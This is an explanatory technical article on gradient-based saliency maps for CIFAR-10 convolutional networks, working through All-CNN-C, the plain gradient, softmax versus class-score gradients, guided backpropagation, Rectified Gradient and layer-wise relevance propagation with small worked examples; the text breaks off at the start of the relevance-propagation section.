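# Gradient-based visualisation of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10

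## The images, the network and the gradient

Gradient-based visualisation is a family of methods for examining an image classifier. Each method takes one number inside the classifier, usually its output for one class, computes how that number would change if the pixels changed slightly, and turns the result into a picture. Most of the methods were developed for convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small grids of learned weights across it. The methods are quick to try on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, because a network for it trains in minutes or less.

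### CIFAR-10

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 as a labelled subset of a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickups. The student labellers kept only photographs with one prominent object of the class, though the object could be partly hidden or seen from an unusual angle.

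In the binary version of the dataset, each image record consists only of one byte for the label followed by 3,072 bytes for the pixels: 1,024 red values, 1,024 green and 1,024 blue. No outline separates the pixels of the ship from those of the sea. A predicted label can be checked against the label byte, but CIFAR-10 has no reference for checking a picture meant to show which pixels mattered.

### From pixels to class scores

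All-CNN-C is a convenient network to follow because it has no pooling layers, which leaves very little in it to explain. Pooling is a fixed operation that shrinks a grid of values, most often by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built All-CNN-C in *Striving for Simplicity* to find out whether a convolutional network needs pooling layers.

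Take a photograph of a ship. It enters as a 32×32 grid with three channels (red, green, blue). The first layer has 96 filters, each a 3×3 grid of weights for each of the three channels, so 27 weights. At every position the network multiplies the 27 values under the filter by the 27 weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces the sum by zero if it is negative. The last step is the ReLU, max(0, z). One filter moved over the whole image produces a grid of activations, its feature map, and 96 filters produce 96 of them. The next layer does the same with those 96 maps as its input channels. Written out for any layer, with *f* the incoming maps, *θ* the weights, *b* the bias and *r* the stride (how many positions the filter moves at a time), the value of output map *o* at position (*i*, *j*) is

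$$c_{i,j,o} = \max\Big(0,\; b_o + \sum_{h,w}\sum_{u} \theta_{h,w,u,o}\, f_{\,ri+h,\; rj+w,\; u}\Big)$$

where *h* and *w* run over the filter's height and width and *u* over the incoming channels. Two of the layers have a stride of two, which halves the height and width of the grid. This is the network's downsampling, and it does the job that pooling does elsewhere.

| Layer | Operation | Output grid | Weights and biases |
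|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 convolution, ReLU | 32×32×96 | 2,688 |
| 2 | 3×3 convolution, ReLU | 32×32×96 | 83,040 |
| 3 | 3×3 convolution, stride 2, ReLU | 16×16×96 | 83,040 |
| 4 | 3×3 convolution, ReLU | 16×16×192 | 166,080 |
| 5 | 3×3 convolution, ReLU | 16×16×192 | 331,968 |
| 6 | 3×3 convolution, stride 2, ReLU | 8×8×192 | 331,968 |
| 7 | 3×3 convolution, ReLU | 6×6×192 | 331,968 |
| 8 | 1×1 convolution, ReLU | 6×6×192 | 37,056 |
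| 9 | 1×1 convolution, ReLU | 6×6×10 | 1,930 |
| | average over the 6×6 grid | 10 class scores | 0 |
| | softmax | 10 probabilities | 0 |

The grid sizes in the table assume a one-pixel border of zeros around the input of each of the first six layers and none around the seventh. This is the simplest padding that gives the 6×6 grid Springenberg and colleagues specify. The network has 1,369,738 parameters.

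Layer 9 has one feature map per class. Each of its 36 positions depends on a window of 27×27 pixels, most of the image, and holds a number for how strongly that window supports the class. The network averages the 36 numbers, and the average is the class score, or logit:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{i,j} A^{c}_{i,j}$$

with *A*ᶜ the map for class *c*. Class activation mapping, a way of showing which regions feed a class score, relies on an average of this kind. The softmax then turns the ten scores into probabilities that sum to one:

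$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Adding the same amount to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the prediction depends only on the differences between scores. A method that differentiates the ship score alone can therefore highlight pixels that raise the truck score just as much.

The ReLU in layer 9 keeps every class score at zero or above. If all 36 values for "frog" are zero, small changes to the pixels will normally leave the frog score at zero. The gradient of that score is then zero at every pixel, and its picture is blank. For visualising unlikely classes, it would be better to train the network without this last ReLU.

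All-CNN-C misclassified 9.08% of the test images when Springenberg and colleagues trained it on the original photographs alone, and 7.25% when they added mirrored and slightly shifted copies (data augmentation). Its parent network, which has max-pooling in place of the two strided layers, had an error of 9.74%. Part of the improvement from 9.74% to 9.08% comes from the extra layers, because a control network with both the additional convolutions and the pooling reached 9.31%. Dropping pooling therefore did not increase the error on CIFAR-10, and All-CNN-C is a fair stand-in for ordinary networks of its size and period.

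Before training, Springenberg and colleagues whitened the images, which removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels, and normalised their contrast. The network's input is therefore a processed image, and computing a gradient with respect to the original photograph's pixels requires carrying the derivative back through the preprocessing as well.

### Where accuracy stands, and why the networks stay small

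In 2014, an error of 9.08% on CIFAR-10 beat the best earlier results without data augmentation. Error rates are now much lower. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) cites the 99.50% accuracy reported in the original vision transformer paper, for a network pre-trained on far larger image collections and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The best classifier in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) misclassifies 0.8% of the test set, and some of the labels it disagrees with are incorrect, so classifiers have little room left to improve. Andrej Karpathy estimated human accuracy at about 94% in 2011, and Jordan (2024) uses that figure as the target in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*.

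Jordan also argues for small networks. His has 1.97 million parameters and seven convolutions, and it reaches 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 processor. Springenberg and colleagues needed up to ten hours to train a network on the hardware of their day. Training this fast makes studies that need many networks practical. Jordan mentions one that used 3 million to work out how a network's output on a test image depends on which examples were in its training set, and another that used 180,000 to measure how much results vary between training runs. Visualisation research also requires training multiple networks, though fewer of them. Some checks on visualisation methods require a network trained on random labels, or a new network for each fraction of pixels removed, and on CIFAR-10 a researcher can repeat them often enough to distinguish a real effect from chance.

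Jordan's network uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so visualisation methods that alter how gradients pass through a ReLU have to be adapted for it. Its 94% accuracy comes from averaging the outputs for six shifted and mirrored copies of each test image. A gradient visualisation is normally computed from a single pass of a single image, for which the accuracy is 93.2%.

Many recent papers use less accurate networks. *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (2025) uses a convolutional network with 552,874 parameters and 86% test accuracy in its case study, and the CIFAR-10 networks in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reach 82 to 84%. Neither paper is about saliency, but they give an idea of what "a small CIFAR-10 network" means today. A picture from such a network may well differ from one made with a 99%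 classifier, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

### The gradient

A network is a chain of simple functions, so by the chain rule its derivative is the product of the derivatives of those functions. Backpropagation computes this product starting from the output.

In a small example, a unit computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 from two pixels and applies a ReLU to get a = max(0, z), and the score is S = 0.5a. For the pixel values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, z is 1.5 and S is 0.75. In the backward pass, the derivative of S with respect to a is 0.5. The ReLU is on, so its derivative is 1 and the 0.5 passes through unchanged. Multiplying by the weights gives gradients of 1 for the first pixel and −1.5 for the second, so brightening x₁ slightly raises the score and brightening x₂ slightly lowers it. If the pixel values are instead x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, z is −2, the ReLU is off and its derivative is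 0. Both pixels then get a gradient of zero, even though the unit is off because x₂ is high. This happens because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current image.

In All-CNN-C, the same procedure starts with a gradient of 1 at one class score. The averaging step passes 1/36 of it to each position in that class's map. At each ReLU, the gradient stays the same where the unit was positive in the forward pass and becomes zero elsewhere. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in the same paper, changes this rule. At each convolution, the gradient for each input value is the sum of the gradients of all the outputs it fed into, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Going back through all nine layers gives 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Changing each of the 3,072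 values slightly and separately, and rerunning the network each time, would give nearly the same numbers but take 3,072 extra forward passes.

Because ReLUs are the only bends in All-CNN-C before the softmax, there is a stronger statement to make. As long as no ReLU switches between on and off, the class score is a linear function of the input, and the gradient *g* is exactly its slope:

$$S_c(x+\delta) = S_c(x) + g\cdot\delta$$

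A network with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs has very many switching points, and some may lie so close to any given image that a small change to the image switches a ReLU.

Training uses the same backward pass to compute a different derivative. It differentiates the loss, typically −log *p* for the correct class, with respect to the 1.4 million weights. The optimiser averages this derivative over a batch of images and moves the weights a small step against it, leaving the images unchanged. Visualisation keeps the weights fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the image. It needs no correct label, so one can compute the gradient of the "truck" score for a photograph of a ship. Because the backward pass is the same, software that can train the network can also produce these pictures with hardly any additional code.

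### One image, or a class in general

People use these methods to ask two questions. One is which pixels mattered when the network scored a particular photograph as a ship. The other is what pattern the ship score, or a unit in a middle layer, responds to in general. To answer the first, they display the gradient for that photograph. To answer the second, they start with a blank or noisy image and repeatedly use the gradient to change its pixels, which can produce an image that drives the chosen score up.

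A picture of what a unit detects may depend on the unit alone or also on a particular photograph, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. Springenberg and colleagues ran into the difference on a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection than CIFAR-10, with 1,000 classes in the version they used. They adapted a method by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus that switches on a single unit and runs the network's operations in reverse down to the pixels. In a network with max-pooling, this method needs a record of where each maximum lay in a real photograph, so its pictures partly reflect that photograph. Without pooling, it needs no photograph. The version without a photograph worked for the first three layers, where each filter gave a recognisable pattern, but it produced no sharp structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues attribute this to higher units responding to many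 varied inputs, so that no single image represents what such a unit detects. They got clear pictures of these units only by using a real photograph again, so those pictures depend on both the unit and the photograph.

An attribution is a number assigned to a pixel or region to indicate how much it mattered for one output on one image. A saliency map displays the attributions as a picture. In the simplest case, the attribution is the gradient. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes this method as taking a single backward pass and giving a map the size of the input. Other methods compute the attributions differently but also produce a saliency map.

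A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network actually uses, whether or not it looks right to a person. Suppose a network recognises ships mainly by the water around them. A faithful map for a ship photograph would highlight the water, and a person glancing at it would probably call it bad. The same person would prefer a map that traced the hull, even though that map would be wrong. Krizhevsky and his colleagues did not supply object outlines with CIFAR-10, but scoring the maps against such outlines would have favoured the one that traced the hull.

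Chaszczewicz points out that the developers of early gradient methods, including SmoothGrad's, compared their maps largely by eye, and that SmoothGrad's developers said they did so because they had no ground truth. Experimenters can get around this by building images in which they know which pixels determine the label, then checking which method finds those pixels. But she notes that a method that does well on constructed images may not do well on the dataset of interest. For a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the evidence has to come from changing the weights, labels or pixels and checking whether the map and the output change as they should.

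## The plain gradient map

The simplest saliency map displays the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave the method its usual form. It is still in use, for example in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), which applies it to CIFAR-10 classifiers as one of two standard methods.

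Simonyan and colleagues start from a classifier so simple that the answer is obvious. Suppose the score for class *c* were a weighted sum of the pixel values *x*:

$$S_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$$

The size of each weight would then give the importance of its pixel. A convolutional network is not linear, but close to one particular image *x*₀ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion):

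$$S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Here *w* is the gradient that backpropagation delivers. It has three entries per pixel, and a picture needs one. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value over the three colour channels:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

A pixel is bright in *M* if a small change to at least one of its colour values would move the score a lot, up or down. Computing the map takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

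The original experiments used a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images. Simonyan and colleagues made each published picture by averaging ten maps, computed from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph. Averaging probably made these pictures cleaner than a single backward pass would.

They also tested whether the maps could locate objects. They took the pixels above a map's 95th percentile as samples of the object's colours and those below the 30th as samples of the background. A colour-based segmentation method then used these samples to separate the object from the background, and they drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, the boxes were wrong on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner of that year's ImageNet localisation contest, whose system was trained on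 location data. The maps therefore contained information about where the object was, though the colour segmentation also contributed to the result. Locating the object does not prove that the maps are faithful to the network.

### A worked example

A network with two pixels, *a* and *b*, is small enough to check by hand:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, b-a), \qquad S = 3h_1 - h_2$$

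At (*a*, *b*) = (1, 0.5), the first unit receives 1.5 and is on, while the second receives −0.5 and is off. Around this point S = 6a − 3b, so the score is 4.5 and the gradient is (6, −3). At (1, 3), the first unit receives −1 and is off, and the second receives 2 and is on. Now S = a − b, the score is −2 and the gradient is (1, −1). The two ReLUs divide all possible images into four regions:

| Region | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Gradient |
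|---|---|---|---|---|
| b below both a and 2a | on | off | 6a − 3b | (6, −3) |
| b between a and 2a, a positive | on | on | 7a − 4b | (7, −4) |
| b above both a and 2a | off | on | a − b | (1, −1) |
| b between 2a and a, a negative | off | off | 0 | (0, 0) |

Negative pixel values do occur in practice, because most networks receive images from which someone has subtracted an average.

The gradient is constant inside a region. With *a* held at 1 and *b* rising from 0.5, the gradient stays at (6, −3) until *b* reaches 1, jumps to (7, −4), and jumps again to (1, −1) when *b* passes 2. The score changes without jumps, from −0.96 at *b* = 1.99 to −1.01 at *b* = 2.01, but the map changes from (7, 4) to (1, 1). In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found similarly sharp changes in an ImageNet network. As they altered a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see, the derivatives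 for a single pixel changed significantly. Such changes are one proposed explanation for the speckled look of most plain gradient maps.

The example also shows that the gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. At (1, 3) the map gives both pixels the same brightness. Setting *a* to zero changes the score from −2 to −3, but setting *b* to zero changes it from −2 to 6, which is eight times as much. The gradient does not reflect this difference because lowering *b* to zero crosses two region boundaries. The opposite error occurs at (1, 0), where *b* is already zero. Setting it to zero changes nothing, but its gradient is still −3.

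Smilkov and colleagues describe the first error as saturation, meaning that a feature can have a strong effect overall but a small derivative at the image in question. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, or average it along a path of images, are meant to measure contribution instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call the plain gradient a reasonable starting point because it approximates each pixel's coefficient locally. The two-pixel network shows that this approximation may hold only very close to the image.

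### Class score or probability

One could also differentiate the probability that comes out of the softmax. Its derivative with respect to the score for class *k* is p_c(1 − p_c) if *k* is the class *c* itself, and −p_c p_k for any other class. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k\Big)$$

The sum is the mean of all ten score gradients, weighted by probability. When the network is confident in *c*, nearly all the weight falls on ∇S_c itself, and the subtraction leaves almost nothing. Taking the *k* = *c* term out of the sum makes the shrinkage explicit:

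$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_{k\neq c} \alpha_k \nabla S_k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}$$

The factor in front is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.0001 at 0.9999. A good CIFAR-10 classifier is very confident on many of its images, so this factor is often very small, which is the usual reason for differentiating the class score instead of the probability.

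The shrinkage usually does no harm, because most software rescales a map so that its brightest pixel is white, which cancels any factor that all the pixels share. It does matter when someone displays several maps on a common scale, because the maps for confidently classified images come out black. Limited numerical precision also causes trouble. In single precision, p_c rounds to exactly 1 when S_c leads the other scores by about 17, and the ∇S_c term then drops out of the result.

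Rescaling leaves the second bracket, in which the gradients of the competing classes are subtracted from the gradient of *c*. Wang and Wang proposed this combination as an explanation method in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), reasoning that features important for one class may be just as important for others.

In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue that the probability is generally a better choice than the class score. Adding the same amount *t*(*x*) to all ten scores doesn't change the softmax output, even if the amount varies with the image, but it changes every score gradient by ∇t. Two training runs could therefore produce networks with identical probabilities near an image but very different plain gradient maps of the class score. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*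 (2020) makes the same observation and leaves open why score gradients still tend to have visible structure. Lerma and Lucas allow, however, that methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with the class score, and by the formula above, the plain gradient is one of these methods. They also tried the logarithm of the probability and saw hardly any difference for most methods. For the plain gradient, the two maps are identical after rescaling, because ∇log p_c is ∇p_c divided by p_c.

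Simonyan and colleagues gave another reason for using the class score when discussing the synthetic class images in the same paper. An optimiser can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the scores of other classes.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) tested the difference on nine ImageNet networks by moving each image's pixels slightly in the direction of a chosen gradient. Following the gradient of the class score raised that score. Following either Wang and Wang's combination or the class's gradient minus that of its strongest competitor raised the probability and the accuracy. The score gradient is therefore suited to asking what raises the ship score, while a contrast between classes is better for asking why the network chose "ship" over the other classes.

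Researchers working on CIFAR-10 still usually differentiate the class score. Bhusal and colleagues use the score of the predicted class. Birchfield (2026) does the same for a small network that distinguishes cats from automobiles, in a set of AI-assisted lecture notes titled *Introduction to Computer Vision*, and leaves it as an exercise to compare the result with the gradient of the probability. Because that network has a single output, the probability gradient has no separate terms for competing classes to subtract. It equals the score gradient times p(1 − p), so the two maps are the same after rescaling.

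### The procedure on CIFAR-10

For a small network, the computation fits in a few lines of code. The image has values from 0 to 1, and `mean` and `std` are the normalisation constants used in training, one pair per colour channel.

```
net.eval()                      # freeze batch norm, switch off dropout
x = (image - mean) / std        # shape 3 × 32 × 32
S = net(x)                      # ten class scores, before the softmax
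c = argmax(S)                   # or any other class
g = gradient of S[c] w.r.t. x   # one backward pass, 3 × 32 × 32
g = g / std                     # slope per unit of original pixel value
M = max over channels of |g|    # 32 × 32
top = 99th percentile of M
M = min(M, top) / top           # 0 to 1; skip if top is 0
show M in grey, each pixel as an 8 × 8 block
```

Several of these lines are choices, and changing them changes the picture even though the network and the photograph stay the same.

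Evaluation mode turns off dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero and would otherwise give a different map on every run. It also changes batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and variance. During training, these come from the current batch, so one image's map would depend on the other images in the batch. Evaluation mode uses stored averages instead. The images then no longer affect one another, so a single backward pass from the sum of their class scores gives a separate, correct gradient for each.

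**Standardisation.** *Showcases integrated gradients on CIFAR10 dataset*, a tutorial for the open-source attribution library Captum, subtracts 0.5 from every colour value and divides the result by 0.5. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the original pixel value is twice the slope with respect to the network's input. The map looks the same either way because every channel is scaled equally. If the divisors differ between channels, converting the slopes to original pixel units can change which channel has the largest value.

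Some networks instead standardise each image by its own statistics. Changing one pixel then changes the statistics too, and the backward pass has to include that effect. *ConwayNet* (2026) reports that, when the contrast of handwritten MNIST digits changed, the derivative with the statistics held fixed was off by 3.6 to 6.6 times the true value, while the full derivative agreed with direct measurement to about one part in ten million. The same measurement is a good test of any implementation. It compares the slope from backpropagation with the change in score per unit change in a colour value, measured between points slightly above and equally far below the original value. A ReLU that switches between the two points will cause some disagreement, so a very small step and double precision are best.

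**Combining the channels.** The largest absolute value is only one option. Take a pixel P with gradients (4, −1, 0) for red, green and blue, and a pixel Q with (2, 2, 2):

| Rule | P | Q | Brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest absolute value | 4 | 2 | P |
| mean absolute value | 1.67 | 2 | Q |
| root of the sum of squares | 4.12 | 3.46 | P |
| signed mean | 1 | 2 | Q |

The signed mean is one third of the slope for brightening the pixel equally in all three channels, so it doesn't show whether the score rises more with red than with green. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a paper on text classifiers, combines three such rules with the choice between score and probability to get six versions of what people loosely call the gradient method. A paper that reports "the gradient" without naming its rule is hard to reproduce.

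**Absolute or signed values.** *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows maps both as absolute values and with separate colours for positive and negative values. Smilkov and colleagues found the sign informative on MNIST, where digits are always white, but found absolute values clearer on ImageNet. They suggest this is because a ball has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. CIFAR-10 has both white ships on dark water and dark ships against bright sky, so absolute values seem the better choice for a single map. However, Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) argue in *A matter of attitude* that keeping the sign, and taking account of the other classes as well as the correct one, better identifies the pixels a network relies on. The sign is indispensable for comparing two classes. A signed map needs the signed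 mean over channels and a colour scale symmetric about zero.

**Clipping.** A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the largest is 20 times the typical value, scaling to the maximum leaves a typical pixel at 5% brightness, and the map looks black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, which changes only about ten pixels on a 32×32 map. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) treats the lower and upper limits of the colour scale as settings of the visualisation, separate from the saliency method. Raising the lower limit turns weak background values black and can make a diffuse map look focused.

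A 32×32 map has to be enlarged to be legible. Repeating each pixel as a block keeps the 1,024 values distinct. Smooth interpolation blends neighbouring pixels into blobs, which can look like coherent regions that are not present in the values. Many tools also lay the map over the photograph, one of several display styles that *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) catalogues. The photograph's edges then show through, and a viewer can easily mistake them for part of the map. Placing the two side by side avoids this.

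### Comparing classes on a misclassified image

A gradient map is computed for one class, which for a misclassified image could be either the true class or the predicted one. In the Captum tutorial, a small network with two convolutional layers and 62,006 parameters classifies a photograph of an airplane as a ship with a probability of 0.668. The tutorial prints "Predicted: ship" above its pictures but computes every map for the true label, airplane. A reader who skims the page could easily mistake the gradient map for an explanation of the error, when it shows what the airplane score is sensitive to.

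A proper comparison of the ship and airplane maps starts with one forward pass and two backward passes, one from each class score. Both maps need the same channel rule and the same colour limits, whatever method produced them. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that, in photographs with several objects, guided backpropagation maps for two different classes marked almost the same pixels and differed only in the size of their values. Scaling each map to its own maximum removes that difference.

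The more useful picture is often the difference between the two gradients:

$$d = \nabla S_{\text{ship}} - \nabla S_{\text{airplane}} = \nabla \log\frac{p_{\text{ship}}}{p_{\text{airplane}}}$$

The subtraction has to come before any absolute value is taken. Suppose that for two grey pixels the ship gradient is (6, −3) and the airplane gradient is (5, 2). The first pixel is brighter in both absolute maps, but the difference is (1, −5), so the second pixel has five times as much influence on which class scores higher. Smilkov and colleagues also subtracted maps, for photographs with a cat and a dog, after scaling each map to the range 0 to 1. This balances the two classes visually, but the result is no longer the gradient of one class's lead over the other.

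The difference also predicts how small changes to the image affect the ship score's lead over the airplane score. In the tutorial's example, the airplane probability is at most 0.332, so the lead is at least log(0.668/0.332), or about 0.70. Moving every colour value by a small amount ε against the sign of *d* should reduce the lead by ε times the sum of the absolute values of *d*. Dividing the lead by that sum estimates the smallest uniform change that would make the two scores equal. Applying this change and rerunning the network shows how well the estimate holds as ReLUs switch on or off.

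Eriksson and colleagues have some evidence that contrasts of this kind are more informative than separate maps. They used photographs of birds and Grad-CAM, which shows coarse regions from a late layer instead of pixels. The score-based maps for the two most probable species looked alike, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. That complementarity is almost inevitable, because when two classes share nearly all the probability, raising one lowers the other. Their better evidence is an experiment in which they blurred everything except the regions marked as favourable to the second species. That species' share of the top two probabilities rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with score-based maps and to 0.759 with contrastive maps. Pixel gradients on 32×32 photographs may separate classes less cleanly.

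With All-CNN-C, whose final ReLU can leave the airplane map blank, *d* may be nothing more than the ship gradient.

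## Changing how gradients pass backward through ReLU

The plain gradient map of a photograph usually looks speckled. Several methods produce much sharper maps, often with clean outlines of the object, by changing only the ReLU step of the backward pass, where they replace the derivative with another rule. The result is no longer a true gradient, and a sharp outline may explain little about why the network predicted its class.

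### Four rules for the same ReLU

Let *z* be the input to a ReLU (its pre-activation), *a* = max(0, *z*) its output, and *R* the gradient that arrives from the layers above. The rule determines *R*′, the value that continues down to the convolution below. With **1**[·] equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the four rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{backpropagation:}\quad & R' = \mathbf{1}[z>0]\;R\\
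\text{deconvnet:}\quad & R' = \mathbf{1}[R>0]\;R\\
\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & R' = \mathbf{1}[z>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R>0]\;R\\
\text{Rectified Gradient:}\quad & R' = \mathbf{1}[a R>\tau]\;R
\end{aligned}$$

where *τ* is a threshold. Five units are enough to tell the rules apart:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pre-activation *z* | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| incoming gradient *R* | −1 | 4 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
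| activation times gradient *aR* | −2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| backpropagation | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Rectified Gradient, *τ* = 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 is off, so a small change to its input has no effect on the score, but the deconvnet rule passes back its gradient of 4. Unit 1 is on and lowers the score, so its gradient is negative, and only backpropagation passes it back.

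Running one of these methods on a CIFAR-10 network means replacing the backward function of every ReLU and otherwise following the procedure for the plain gradient map. In PyTorch, it is easy to miss a ReLU that the code calls as a function instead of a module. A missed ReLU keeps its true derivative without any warning, so it is worth testing the modified function on the five units above first.

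### Deconvnet and guided backpropagation

The deconvnet (deconvolutional network) is Zeiler and Fergus's method of running a network in reverse from a single unit. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they call the recorded positions of the pooling maxima "switches". Springenberg and colleagues point out that the deconvnet is equivalent to an ordinary backward pass except at the ReLUs.

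Without pooling, the deconvnet rule produces a map that does not depend on the image. In the two-pixel network from the previous section, S = 3h₁ − h₂ with h₁ = max(0, 2a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a), the gradient arriving at h₁ is 3 and the one arriving at h₂ is −1. The deconvnet rule passes the 3 and blocks the −1, giving (6, −3) for every image. For the same reason, All-CNN-C's deconvnet map for the ship score is the same for every photograph in CIFAR-10.

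Guided backpropagation also requires the unit to be on, which restores the dependence on the image. Springenberg and colleagues block negative gradients because these belong to units that lower the activation they want to visualise. At (*a*, *b*) = (1, 1.5), where both hidden units are on, blocking them changes the gradient from (7, −4) to (6, −3). At (1, 3), h₁ is off and h₂ has a negative gradient, so the guided map is blank, although the score is −2 and depends on both pixels. Guided backpropagation omits evidence against a class whenever that evidence reaches the score only through negative gradients.

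Springenberg and colleagues trained All-CNN-C on CIFAR-10, but they made their published pictures with ImageNet networks. The main network had twelve convolutional layers and no pooling. After training, they replaced its strides with 2×2 max-pooling to provide the switches that the deconvnet needs. Guided backpropagation, unlike the deconvnet, worked equally well with and without switches. Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. In both comparisons they judged picture quality, using photographs far larger than CIFAR-10's 32×32 pixels.

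### Rectified Gradient

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, attribute the speckle to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs, and they remove it by blocking all but the most influential units at every layer. They measure influence by multiplying a unit's activation by its gradient. To justify this measure, they use a linear score, a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ plus a constant, with activations of (3, 2, 1, 0), so the four units contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0. Ranking the units by activation would select a₁, which contributes only 3, and ranking them by gradient would select a₄, which contributes nothing. The absolute value of the product selects a₃, the strongest evidence against the class. The signed product selects a₂, the strongest evidence for the class, which is what they want because the network predicts the class with the highest score.

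The method sets *τ* separately at each layer, as a percentile *q* of the products in that layer. With *q* = 98, the value used for most comparisons, about 2% of the units pass a gradient on. In the first layer of All-CNN-C, that would be roughly 2,000 of 98,304 units. Finally, the method multiplies each gradient value by the corresponding input value and sets negative results to zero. If *τ* is zero, the method reduces to guided backpropagation followed by this last step.

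The threshold strongly affects the map. On ImageNet photographs of a cabbage butterfly, the maps hardly changed between *q* = 20 and *q* = 80 and resembled guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because most activations are zero, which keeps *τ* near zero. With *q* between 80 and 90, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass, and above 95 they showed mainly the spots on its wing. A reader who sees only a map made with *q* above 95 could conclude that the network ignores the flowers, when the choice of *q* removed them.

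Convolutions usually add a border of zeros, which can produce high activations along the edge, so Kim and colleagues set the edge of the gradient to zero before passing it back through each padded convolution. They found no significant harm from this refinement, but it is risky on small images. The edge of an 8×8 feature map accounts for 28 of the 64 positions, so a CIFAR-10 network could lose much of its signal.

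The CIFAR-10 measurements used a network with a test accuracy of 74.6%. It had four convolutional layers and two dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer. On 100 correctly classified images, Rectified Gradient put less attribution on the background than the methods it was compared with, even after the other maps were thresholded to be similarly sparse. This counts in its favour only if the network makes little use of the background. Rectified Gradient also scored best in the removal tests.

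### Redistributing the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, does not start from a derivative. It takes the class score as an amount to distribute, divides it among the units of the layer below, divides each unit's share again, and continues down to the pixels. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, analyse several versions. In the basic one, lower unit *i* receives

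$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, r_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

where *r*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j* above, *aᵢ* the activation of the lower unit and *wᵢⱼ* the weight between them. Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. If biases are left out, the shares of *r*ⱼ add up to *r*ⱼ, so each layer holds the same total.

Suppose two lower units have activations 2 and 1 and connect to *j* with weights 3 and −2. They contribute 6 and −2, which sum to 4. If *j* has a relevance of 4, the two units receive shares of 6 and −2. In a network of ReLUs, linear layers and max-pooling, this version gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, so Sixt and colleagues treat it as a gradient method.

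Another version handles positive and negative contributions separately:

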